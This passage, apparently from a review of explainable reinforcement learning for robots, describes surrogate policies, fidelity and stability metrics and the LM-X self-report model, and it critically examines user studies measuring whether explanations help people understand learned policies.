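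In a user study, participants rated trees and lists of rules as more helpful than a neural network and used them more efficiently. This is a weak comparison, because neural networks are hard for people to read.

### Asking for the rule

Most users will not want the whole tree. The method in Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017) lets them ask about part of the policy instead. A user can ask when the robot does something, why it doesn't do something, or what it does under certain conditions, according to *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), which adapts the method to teams of robots.

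To answer a question about when the robot takes an action, the program describes each recorded state by a list of yes-or-no features. It separates the states in which the robot takes that action from the rest, and looks for the shortest logical formula that fits only the first group. It then uses a template to turn the formula into a sentence.

Suppose the kitchen arm waits in three situations: a hand is near and the refrigerator is open, a hand is near and the refrigerator is closed, or no hand is near and the refrigerator is closed. It moves only when no hand is near and the refrigerator is open. The program can summarize the three waiting situations as "I wait when a hand is near or the refrigerator is closed".

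The search for the shortest formula becomes very slow with many features, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. When Boggess and colleagues applied the original approach to a team of four simulated rescue robots, it had not answered a "when" question after an hour. They reduced the time to about 31 milliseconds by removing robots and features irrelevant to the question. Engineers had to specify which features were relevant and which tasks required cooperation, so part of each explanation came from people who already understood the task.

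In a screen study with 116 people, participants answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the shorter explanations and 2.3 with the original ones. Guessing every answer would yield about 2.4, judging by the sample questions that Boggess and colleagues published, so the original explanations did not help participants answer these questions. They mentioned fires irrelevant to a rescue and could omit that the rescue required two robots.

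### Summaries for teams of robots

A team is harder to summarise than a single robot, because users also need to know which robots work together. In one of Boggess and colleagues' grid worlds, a drone and two ground vehicles have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. With only six yes-or-no features, the team's policy produced 63 states and 577 transitions between them.

To summarise the robots' behaviour, the program counts how often each state follows another and finds the most probable path from the start to the end of the mission. It then keeps only the completed tasks and puts them in a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. The chart shows the drone and a ground vehicle rescuing the victim, then the two ground vehicles removing the obstacle, then the drone putting out the fire.

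Even the most probable path may be unlikely. This one has eight states, and if each of its seven transitions had a probability of 80%, the team would follow the whole path only 21% of the time. The chart may be right more often than that, since different paths can include the same tasks in the same order, but it doesn't show the user how often it is right.

Boggess and colleagues compared the charts with animations of the same path. On average, the 116 participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with charts and 0.9 with animations. One question was which robots were required to remove an obstacle, and the chart puts those robots in the same column. So people can look up such facts more easily in a chart than in an animation, but this doesn't show that they could predict what the team would do if a robot broke down. Participants rated charts significantly higher than animations on only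 one of seven measures, completeness.

The 2022 method treats the team as if it had one joint policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only the squares around it. The robots share no clock, so the order of two tasks may be unknown. If one robot does task A and then helps with C, while another does B and then helps with C, the program can determine that A and B both come before C, but it leaves the order of A and B open.

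The program records these relations in a *Hasse diagram*, in which an arrow joins two tasks only if their order is certain. It also describes them in words, using "must" for definite conditions and "may" for possible ones. For the largest rescue team, with nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram had eight points, while a method adapted from one for single robots produced graphs with 534.

In the user study, 20 people saw the diagrams' content as a table of tasks and a list of rules about their order, with the three most frequent plans and how often each occurred. They answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the adapted method. Boggess and colleagues built the adapted method for comparison because no summary method for such teams existed. The adapted method showed a separate graph for each robot, so participants had to work out for themselves how the robots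 cooperated. Participants learned their scores before rating the summaries, but again they rated only completeness significantly higher. In a separate study with 21 people, the explanations with "must" and "may" improved answers to all three kinds of question.

These summaries describe recorded runs, which varied widely. The largest rescue team produced 100 different diagrams in 100 runs. Many had similar structures, but a supervisor who memorised the most frequent plan would still often see a different one.

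### What each approach asks of the user

| Approach | What the user has to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Judge a few moments and notice which dangers are missing | Routine behaviour, and dangers the robot has not learned to recognise |
| Demonstrations | Infer what the robot trades off, then work out its route | Habits and faults that no reward explains |
| Decision tree or rules | Read the rules and apply them to the situation | Features nobody supplied, and exceptions dropped to keep the rules short |
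| Team summary | Look up who does which task and in what order | How each robot does its task, and less common plans |

Critical states suit a supervisor who already knows the job, because she has to recognise wrong actions herself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a considerable burden. Demonstrations take longer, but they could help someone who has to predict the robot's behaviour in many new layouts, provided that the robot follows a simple reward. Rules suit a co-worker with a particular question. None of these studies compared the three approaches with one another. Huang and colleagues compared critical states with other recordings, Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing demonstrations, and Boggess and colleagues compared formats for a summary.

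A surrogate can include a rule that the robot has never followed, whereas a recording of the real policy shows something the robot did, even if that behavior is unrepresentative. A user who reads only the rule cannot notice the error, so engineers have to measure a surrogate's fidelity before they give it to anyone.

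## Checking an explanation without participants

Engineers should check fidelity first, because a false explanation isn't useful even if it is short and clear. Next they can measure how much reward the robot loses when the surrogate controls it, how much the explanation varies between nearly identical situations, and how long the explanation is. Finally, they can give the explanation to a simulated learner and score its predictions of the robot's behavior.

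### Fidelity

The fidelity of a surrogate is usually the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the policy. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use the formula

F = (1/|S|) · Σ 1{π̂(s) = π(s)}

where S is the set of tested states, π is the policy and π̂ is the surrogate. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't.

Suppose a surrogate for the kitchen arm agrees with the policy in 970 of 1,000 visited states, so its fidelity is 97%. A person was near the arm in 40 of the 1,000 states, and 20 of the 30 disagreements occurred in those 40. Fidelity is therefore 99% when no one is near the arm but 50% when someone is, which would be no better than tossing a coin if the arm could only move or wait.

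Forty states are too few to measure that 50% precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 34% to 66%, and the true uncertainty is larger because successive moments in a recording resemble one another. The engineer could generate several hundred more such states in a simulator. She could also give states near people ten times the weight, which would lower the overall score to 85%. But the choice of ten is arbitrary, and reporting two separate percentages is clearer.

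Fidelity can also be high simply because a policy almost always chooses the same action. One of the policies that Qian and colleagues trained to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Its surrogate, a tree with no questions, matches it perfectly, and Qian and colleagues rightly treat such cases as uninformative. Similarly, if a kitchen arm waits 95% of the time, a surrogate that always predicts waiting will score 95%.

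For an arm with continuous movements, the surrogate will almost never match the policy exactly. Engineers can instead measure the distance between the two outputs, as Qing and colleagues describe, but then they have to decide how large a difference matters. That depends on where the arm is, since a difference of five millimetres matters more beside a wine glass than in mid-air.

Even a perfect match between actions doesn't prove that the stated reason is right. If the explanation is "I waited because a hand was near", an engineer can remove the hand from a simulated scene and run the policy again. If the arm still waits, the hand was probably not the deciding factor. Researchers test saliency maps in similar ways. They scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes, alter the highlighted parts of the picture, or retrain the network without those parts. In the position paper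 *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

### The reward lost

To find out whether the disagreements matter, an engineer can let the surrogate control the robot, preferably in a simulator. The loss is

J(π) − J(π̂)

where J is the average total reward, discounted as usual, that each policy earns. Small disagreements can add up. If a surrogate matched the policy 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would reproduce 50 successive choices only 22% of the time. One wrong move can also lead to a situation that never occurred in the recordings, where the surrogate has nothing to imitate.

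Qian and colleagues measured both fidelity and reward in two Atari games and in LunarLander, a simulation in which a program fires engines to land a craft between two flags. For one of the LunarLander policies, they compared a decision tree with a *logistic regression*, which scores each action by a weighted sum of features. The tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward. The logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. (This was one of the weaker policies, so twice its reward may not be much.)

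Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the policy. If the surrogate only explains the policy, fidelity should come first, because a surrogate that flies the lander twice as well as the policy misdescribes it, and users would expect landings that the policy can't manage. The difference in reward is still worth measuring, since a large gap in either direction shows that the disagreements between surrogate and policy affect performance.

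A low reward can also show that a surrogate is badly designed. Qian and colleagues tried linear regression, which calculates a single number, and rounded the result to the nearest action, so 6.76 becomes action 7. But the action numbers are only labels, so a state halfway between action 2 and action 6 would produce action 4, which may be unrelated to either. In RoadRunner, a game with 18 actions, this surrogate earned almost no reward.

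### Stability and length

An explanation is *stable* if it stays the same when the state changes slightly. Qing and colleagues call this robustness and describe tests that disturb the robot's input or the network's parameters, then compare the explanations before and after. The field has no standard formula, but a simple score would be

stability = (1/n) · Σ 1{E(s + δᵢ) = E(s)}

where E(s) is the explanation given in state s, and δ₁ to δₙ are small changes, such as moving a can by two millimetres. The engineer should count only changes that leave the robot's action the same. If the can moves out of range and the arm stops reaching for it, the explanation ought to change as well. For explanations in free text, she also needs a way to decide whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

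A high score isn't enough by itself, because a robot that always answered "I am doing my job" would be perfectly stable.

Length is easier to measure, because engineers can count the words in a sentence, the rules in a list or the questions in a tree. But length and fidelity must be measured on the same version of the explanation. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels of questions to make them readable, but calculated fidelity and reward for the full trees, so readers don't know how often the short trees match the robot's policy.

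### A learner made of code

A simulated learner is a program that stands in for the user. The engineer gives it an explanation and asks it to predict the robot's actions in a set of new states, T:

score = (1/|T|) · Σ 1{L(E, s) = π(s)}

Here L(E, s) is the action that the learner predicts in state s after receiving explanation E.

After the two demonstrations with mud, for example, a simulated learner could predict every choice the delivery robot makes about a single patch. It could do this because its designer gave it the right assumptions about the robot and flawless arithmetic, and a person may have neither. Lee and colleagues used a similar model of the learner to choose demonstrations, but found no significant overall benefit for real people.

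Simulated learners are more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them. If a program with perfect memory cannot predict the robot's behavior from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks necessary information, unless people could supply it from common sense. An engineer might use a language model as the learner to get some of that common sense, but then she could no longer list the assumptions she was making about people.

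### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting evaluations of explanations into three levels by how people take part. Moshkovitz and colleagues summarise the levels, and the table adds examples from robotics.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Calculating a surrogate's fidelity |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Predicting a robot's route in a grid world |
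| Application-grounded | Experts doing real work | Warehouse staff using a robot's explanations during a shift |

All five checks are functionally grounded, including the simulated learner, because no person takes part. The upper two levels do not separate studies by whether they use a screen or a physical robot. For example, students who pass blocks to a real arm in a laboratory share a space with the robot, but their task is still simplified. In a home, the "expert" is presumably whoever lives with the robot.

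Moshkovitz and colleagues add that researchers can sometimes prove a property mathematically instead of measuring it. When a decision tree itself controls the robot, for example, nobody needs to measure its fidelity.

### Why compute first

These checks are worth running before recruiting anyone, mainly because participants usually can't tell whether an explanation is true. Suppose the surrogate in the illustration gives the rule "I wait when a person is near", but the arm keeps moving in half of those cases. People would probably find the rule clear and reassuring, and they might rate it highly. A fidelity test would reveal the problem and take only some computing time. Zhang and colleagues' participants had trouble spotting such errors, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that generated explanations can sound coherent without reflecting what the model does.

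Computed checks are also repeatable. After every software update, an engineer can run the new policy on the same 10,000 states and compare the results, whereas people who took part in the first test would remember it. The engineer can also simulate a hand under the robot's arm a thousand times without risk of injury.

Many people who use explanation methods skip even these checks. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners from across AI. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness (another word for fidelity) or had assumed it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

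### Foundations before more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to researchers producing methods before they had agreed on what an explanation is, which properties it needs and how to test them. They call for more work on those questions and less on new methods, but not for a pause in developing methods.

To support this argument, they had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, because the team disagreed with three of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and that 12% error rate is as large as the smaller percentages. Such errors could not easily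 explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

Deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability can't count on doing the same. Deep learning researchers could see whether they were making progress because their programs' predictions became more accurate, and explainability has no comparable signal. This is their most convincing argument, and it applies to robots too. A researcher who raises fidelity from 94% to 97% can't yet say whether any user is better off.

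Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that quick, unrigorous methods can help practitioners now. Their survey gives this some support: about three-quarters of respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But they caution that people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond, and that in earlier research, practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

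Only 12 of the 34 respondents used quantitative measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore such measures because nobody has shown that the measures matter for real work. That is plausible, but convenience could also be a reason, since respondents most often chose their explanation methods for ease of use or good documentation.

The proposed remedy is to treat each metric as a hypothesis about a particular task. Before using stability to compare explanations for a robot's co-workers, for instance, researchers would test whether people who receive more stable explanations do the job better. If they do, later teams could use the metric as a cheaper substitute for some studies. This approach still depends on participants, at least at first, and a metric that worked for warehouse staff would need another test before being used in a kitchen.

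### Faithful but unreadable

A surrogate can reproduce a policy accurately and still be meaningless to a user. Qian and colleagues first used a neural network to compress the pictures in Ms. Pac-Man into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, none of which has a known meaning. One path through the resulting decision tree chooses action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. The policy chose action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that followed this path.

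Qian and colleagues also used a language model to turn the path into plain English. Their instructions asked for a reason in terms of the game, but the answer was that F13 "exceeded its root threshold" while F7 and F11 were below theirs. The model had no information about ghosts or pellets. The explanation is accurate, short and probably stable, but a player would learn nothing from it. By contrast, the trees for LunarLander refer to speed and angle, which people can understand, although fidelity is calculated the same way for both.

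Readable explanations can be useless too. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly tells people its decision would change if their age were different, which they can't act on. Similarly, a robot might report that it would have reached the bottle if the kitchen had been narrower.

### LM-X, a model that calls itself explainable

*LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot control model with about 6 billion parameters that outputs signals about its own behaviour as it works. The model learned from more than 20,000 hours of recorded robot movements, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts. It was trained by supervised learning, but one of its signals borrows reinforcement learning's idea of total future reward.

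That signal measures progress. Every step before the end counts as −1, success adds nothing, and failure subtracts a large constant, C. With 90 steps to go, the correct value is −90 if the attempt will succeed and −90 − C if it will fail. A second signal predicts the movements that lead to the next event, such as closing the gripper on an object. A third estimates how unreliable the current movement is.

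| Signal | Result on seven real-robot tasks |
|---|---|
| Progress | Average rank correlation of 0.91 with the correct values |
| Next event | Average squared error of 0.520, down from 0.884 without the large-scale training |
| Uncertainty | Score of 0.59 for detecting the least accurate movements, where chance would give about 0.10; average warning of 1.54 seconds before a failure |

The rank correlation for progress is weak evidence because the correct value rises by one at every step, even in a failed attempt, so a stopwatch would achieve a perfect correlation of 1. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that elapsed time could explain a rising signal, and they point to recordings in which the signal fell, for example when a robot abandoned an object without grasping it. Those drops are better evidence of what the signal tracks, but they come from a few selected episodes, and each one lowers the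 correlation. The signal also rose when a gripper merely came into the camera's view. The squared error is a harder test because a stopwatch can't measure how much time is left, and large-scale training reduced that error from 0.100 to 0.050.

The next-event score compares the model's prediction with held-out recordings, not with what the robot went on to do. This matters because Lou and colleagues describe the signals as part of the robot's control, not as a commentary added afterwards. But in four of the seven real-robot tasks, they switched off the direct link from the event prediction to the movements because the robot did better without it during validation. In a simulated test, the model opened a microwave in 2% of attempts with the link and 62% without it. Even without the link, the prediction and the movement draw on the same analysis of the scene, so they may usually agree, but the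 published scores don't measure how often.

The uncertainty signal has the most practical evidence. Lou and colleagues set the alarm to go off in 10% of successful attempts, then measured how early it went off in ten failures per task. They report the average warning time but not how many failures came without a warning.

LM-X also completed 73.5% of its real-robot attempts, compared with 50.7% for a leading rival, GR00T N1.7. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only 20 attempts per task and no confidence intervals. A higher success rate isn't evidence of a better explanation, but it does suggest that a robot can report on itself without getting worse at its job. In a smaller simulated experiment, training with all three signals raised success from 63.6% to 79.6%.

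Lou and colleagues acknowledge that "explicitness does not guarantee causal faithfulness". They propose covering objects, moving them or changing the instructions to see whether each signal responds to the right cause, but have not yet run these tests.

People operated robots to record demonstrations and checked where each event began and ended, but no participants used the signals, and nobody tested whether a user could understand them. The next-event signal consists of up to 60 successive robot movements, so it would first need translating into a phrase such as "closing the gripper". The uncertainty alarm would be easier to display. A warning of 1.54 seconds might be enough for software to slow the arm, but only a test with people could show whether someone at the counter would notice it and catch the can.

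## Testing whether people understand the robot

Finding out whether someone at the counter would notice the arm's warning, or understand why the arm stops, requires studying people. Researchers try to measure understanding with a *comprehension study*, in which they explain a robot to participants and then test what they have learned about it. An *objective measure* scores what participants do, such as correctly predicting the robot's next action. A *self-report* is a participant's own rating of her understanding, confidence, trust or satisfaction, and it can differ greatly from the objective measure.

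### Designing a comprehension study

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the sentence "I wait when a hand is near" helps people predict the kitchen arm's next move. She shows 50 people videos of the arm along with the sentence, and they then predict its next move correctly 80% of the time. People who saw only the videos might have done just as well, so she needs a comparison group that sees the same videos without the sentence, and she needs to assign people to the two groups at random. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation condition in any study, partly because it shows whether people are guessing or favour certain answers.

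The group with the sentence might do better only because reading any sentence makes people watch more carefully. A *placebo explanation* has the form of an explanation but no useful information about the decision, for example "I waited because waiting was the appropriate action". *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy people more than no explanation, which would make a placebo the fairer baseline. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), very few studies use one.

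*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compared real explanations with placebos, although its experiment did not involve robots. Participants judged how large a prediction program's error was. Some also read a language model's explanation of that prediction, and others read a placebo, which was an explanation of a different prediction. Participants were right 45.0% of the time with no written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 with no written explanation to 3.95 with real explanations and 3.90 with placebos. Only the rise with real explanations was statistically significant, but confidence did not differ significantly between real explanations and placebos. Without the placebo group, the researchers might have credited the extra confidence to the content of the explanations.

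Using an explanation from another case as a control is harder with a robot. An explanation of what the arm did five minutes ago doesn't explain its current move, but it is still true of the arm's policy, so people could learn from it. An explanation from a different robot could teach them something false, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. A sentence of the same length with no useful information avoids both problems, though some participants will notice that it is uninformative.

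The test should use new situations, because otherwise people can pass by remembering that the arm waited when the red cup was on the table. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan used new layouts and disguised what the taxi and skateboard worlds represented, presumably so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about taxis.

Participants should also resemble the people who will use the explanation. An engineer debugging the arm knows what a reward is, but the owner's son probably doesn't. Participants who don't know may not understand the explanation itself, and a study should be able to detect this. *xSRL* (2024) tested explanations of simulated navigation agents on 270 people, some of them students and others recruited online. One question checked whether participants understood the explanation and its Q-values, and another asked why the agent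 had chosen its action. If people understand the explanation but still can't say why the agent acted, simpler wording is unlikely to help.

### What to ask participants

Gyevnar and Towers compare five objective measures for people who want to find faults in a learned policy, and treat measures of teamwork separately. The questions below apply the five measures to the kitchen arm.

| Measure | Question | What it favours | How the explanation can contain the answer |
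|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the arm do now? | Explanations of single moves | It names the move |
| Goal | What is the arm trying to achieve overall? | Accounts of long-term behaviour | It names the goal or includes a telltale sign of it |
| Sub-goal | What is the arm trying to do over the next few moves? | Accounts of the stages of a long task | It names the current stage |
| Counterfactual change | What would have to be different for the arm to reach instead of wait? | Accounts of what a decision depends on, and readable policies such as trees | It states the change |
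| Time | How long does the participant take to answer? | Short, simple explanations | Any of the above also speeds up the answer |

Predictions of the robot's next action are the easiest to test, because researchers only need to sample situations and record what the policy does. But a robot may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one of them may show little understanding of its overall behavior. For a robot arm that moves continuously, Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering participants a selection of actions. The difficulty then depends on the wrong options. If the choice is between reaching for a cup and hitting the refrigerator, most people could answer correctly.

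To test whether people understand a robot's goal, researchers train several policies with different rewards and ask participants which one they are looking at. Researchers know the right answer because they set the rewards. Sub-goals are harder to test because nobody has an objective method for finding a policy's "true" sub-goal, so researchers may have to label situations by hand. Counterfactual changes are easier to check. When a participant thinks the arm would reach if the hand were farther away, the engineer can move the hand in a simulator and run the policy again. Proving that this is the smallest change that would make the arm reach takes far more computation.

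Response time is easy to record, but it is noisy, and participants can answer quickly because they are guessing. It makes more sense as a supplement to another measure than as a test of understanding on its own.

Any test of understanding only measures reading if the explanation contains the answer. Participants who saw the reward bars for Pac-Man or the charts for robot teams could look up much of what the researchers asked. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a test of whether people can predict the next action rules out explanations that mention it, even where users need that information. The son at the counter, for instance, mainly needs to know what the arm is about to reach for. A better solution is to show participants the explanation they would get in real use, then take it away and ask about a new situation.

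Researchers can also ask people what caused a failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people who were not AI experts tried to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had made it do something unexpected or undesirable. A co-worker faces a similar question when the screw-sorting robot stops. The researchers randomly assigned 37 participants to receive explanations and 33 to receive none. The study had no placebo group, so any benefit could come partly from having something to read.

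### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the goal measure in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts the pills make vulnerable, and a third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

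The study recruited 100 English speakers online in North America and the UK. Each saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options. They did this four times for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Afterwards, participants rated each kind from 1 to 5 for how well it helped them understand the goal and how easy it made the task.

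| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding | Self-rated ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment during training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

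To judge whether 34.9% is better than guessing, one can start with the standard error, which measures how much a percentage would typically vary by luck:

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ] = √[ 0.25 × 0.75 / 400 ] ≈ 0.022

That is about 2.2 percentage points. The reward summaries scored 9.9 points above chance, or 4.6 standard errors, which looks like a clear success.

Most of the gain came from a single goal, though. Participants correctly identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time. It was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign in the summary was enough to identify it. If each goal accounts for a quarter of the answers, the average for the other three was about 29.7%. With 300 answers, the standard error is 2.5 points, so 29.7% is 1.9 standard errors above chance, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

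Even this calculation usually understates the true error, because the formula treats the 400 answers as if each came from a different person. Someone who misreads one chart will probably misread the next. In the worst case, each person would get all four answers right or all four wrong, which would leave only 100 independent results and double the standard error to 4.3 points.

The published scores suggest a smaller effect. With the videos, 44 people got at least three answers right and nine got none. If the answers were independent, those numbers would be about 36 and five. This extra spread raises the standard error by roughly a sixth. Scores for the reward summaries show no sign of extra spread, but five people answered each question, and a misleading chart could have misled all five. So it is unclear whether the summaries helped with the three goals that lacked the minus sign.

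The result for the videos is much more reliable. It is more than six standard errors above chance even in the worst case, and participants did better than chance on every goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. Videos have an obvious advantage here because people can see Ms. Pac-Man chasing ghosts. The method searches the agent's training for a moment like the current one, but no group watched ordinary recordings of the same agent, so the study doesn't show whether the search was necessary.

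The study did not include a no-explanation condition either, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a sentence describing the next action could sometimes serve as one. Participants who read such sentences scored 28.7%. Those given the reward summaries scored 6.2 points higher, again about 1.9 standard errors by the simple formula. Towers also helped devise three of the four methods, including the two most successful. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a test about goals suits methods designed to describe an agent's future.

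The saliency maps may have misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to die, for example, 37 of 100 answers were that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, neural networks use different parts of the picture from the ones people think matter, so a sensible reading of the map leads people to the wrong answer.

### Feeling informed

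Towers and colleagues found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their own ratings of ease or understanding. The videos ranked first in both accuracy and ratings. However, participants rated their understanding almost as highly with the next-action sentences, even though they were right nearly twice as often with the videos. The reward summaries had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy.

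Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Higher confidence was a sign of a correct answer mainly when the explanation had been informative. With the videos, participants were right in 31% of the answers they felt unconfident about and 60% of those they felt very confident about. With the next-action sentences, only 21% of their 48 very confident answers were right. With the saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and about 24% of those 188 were right.

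Answer times were not very informative. They differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers only for the next-action sentences (p = 0.029), and four such tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 even if no real differences exist. People who spent longer on the whole survey were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.325). Some of the fastest may not have been paying attention, since the survey had comprehension questions but no attention checks along the way.

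### Predicting moves in StarCraft II

Madumal, Miller and colleagues came closer to the design described above when they tested the causal explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They split 120 Mechanical Turk workers evenly into four groups. One group watched a program play StarCraft II without any explanation. Another received a simple explanation that named a quantity the program's action was likely to increase. The third received short causal explanations, and the fourth received detailed ones.

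Participants watched five 15-second clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask why the program had or had not taken an action. They then predicted its next move in eight new clips. In four of these, the program's reasons followed a causal chain that participants had seen before, but with different numbers. The other four required them to combine chains from different clips. Someone who had only memorised the explanations would have struggled with those, and participants did slightly worse on them.

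A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none. The average scores out of 16 were 10.90 with short causal explanations, 10.20 with detailed ones, 8.97 with simple explanations and 8.53 with none. A participant who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. The averages barely changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for that answer, so few people can have used it. Under this stricter scoring, people with short causal explanations predicted about 5.5 of the eight moves correctly, compared with 4.2 for people with no explanation.

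The short causal explanations were significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the simple explanations (p = 0.034). The second comparison matters more because both groups had text and a diagram to study, so having something to read cannot explain the whole difference. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097).

Participants rated the short causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and better at giving enough detail than the simple ones. But their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly (p = 0.316), even though the prediction test had shown that the causal explanations improved it. Groups of 30 may have been too small to detect a difference in these ratings. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, by contrast, people often thought they understood more than they did.

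Explanations did not significantly affect trust either, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that their program may not have been a trustworthy player. That would be a reasonable explanation, because understanding a weak player should not make someone trust it more.

The method would probably not work as well for a robot arm. Before recruiting participants, Madumal and colleagues checked whether their causal models could predict the programs' actions by computation. The StarCraft model was right about 95% of the time with the simplest type of equation, but the model for a simulated two-legged walker was right only 57% of the time. The walker has continuous actions, which the method could not handle accurately.

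### Seven ways to explain a quiz answer

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more kinds of explanation than either game study did. They had 286 people read short paragraphs about imaginary characters and answer multiple-choice questions, such as what a character would probably prefer. A virtual adviser suggested an answer to each question. Seven groups also each received a different kind of explanation, and an eighth received none.

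The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and improved them in pilot studies; there was no learned policy to explain. Participants saw the adviser only as a photograph of a Nao robot. The adviser gave wrong advice on five of the 14 main questions, each time with an explanation that supported the wrong answer.

The type of explanation affected how people rated the adviser. On a 30-item questionnaire worth up to 210 points, those who learned what would have changed the answer gave an average of 177, and those who saw similar past cases gave 172. Those who saw probability scores gave the lowest average, 145, significantly below every other kind of explanation. Novices in the earlier survey of 228 people had found percentages far more useful than Q-values, but Q-values were a much weaker alternative than the explanations compared here.

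Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on the objective measures, which were accuracy, completion time and how often people followed the advice. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it provides no evidence that the best-liked explanations helped people answer more questions correctly.

Across all participants, those who rated the adviser higher were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15. Ratings therefore account for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy ranks. Trust correlated much more strongly with the ratings, at 0.56, which is less surprising because both were self-reports about the same adviser.

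The group that received no explanations gave an average of 158 points, or more than 5 out of 7 per item, on a questionnaire with statements such as "The explanations were useful". People may have treated the suggested answer as an explanation, or they may just have been polite. Either way, a rating of 5 out of 7 for a real explanation would be unimpressive.

### Weak baselines and unrealistic users

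The strongest comparative evidence on whether explanations help people understand a learned policy comes from three studies using the video games Ms. Pac-Man and StarCraft II, not robots. The largest of the three didn't test a policy. These studies are still better designed than much of the literature. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most of the user studies they analysed lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most also use participants and settings that differ greatly from those the explanations are meant for.

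The three studies share some of these faults:

| Study | No-explanation group | Placebo | Test without the explanation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | No, though the next-action sentence comes close | No | No | Lay people online, in a task modelled on debugging |
| Madumal and colleagues | Yes | No, but a simpler explanation served as a comparison | Yes | Online workers, mostly with little experience of StarCraft II |
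| Silva and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Online workers answering quiz questions |

The mismatch is clearest in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Towers and colleagues designed goal identification to resemble how practitioners look for faults, but they tested it on members of the public. Participants found the expected rewards hardest to understand, though engineers might have made much better use of them. The low scores are therefore better evidence about whether lay users could read these explanations than about whether the explanations help with debugging.

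Pičulin and colleagues want researchers to rely less on evaluation without participants and to hold user studies to higher standards. Both demands cost money, partly because a convincing study needs more people than many researchers recruit. Suppose the engineer expects a good explanation of the kitchen arm to raise correct predictions from 55% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

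n = 7.84 × [ 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.30 ] / 0.15² ≈ 160

people in each group if everyone makes one prediction. Asking more questions reduces this number. With eight predictions each, and answers as closely related as those about the Ms. Pac-Man videos, 37 people per group would be enough. But eight predictions about one arm in one kitchen would still leave her knowing little about other robots.

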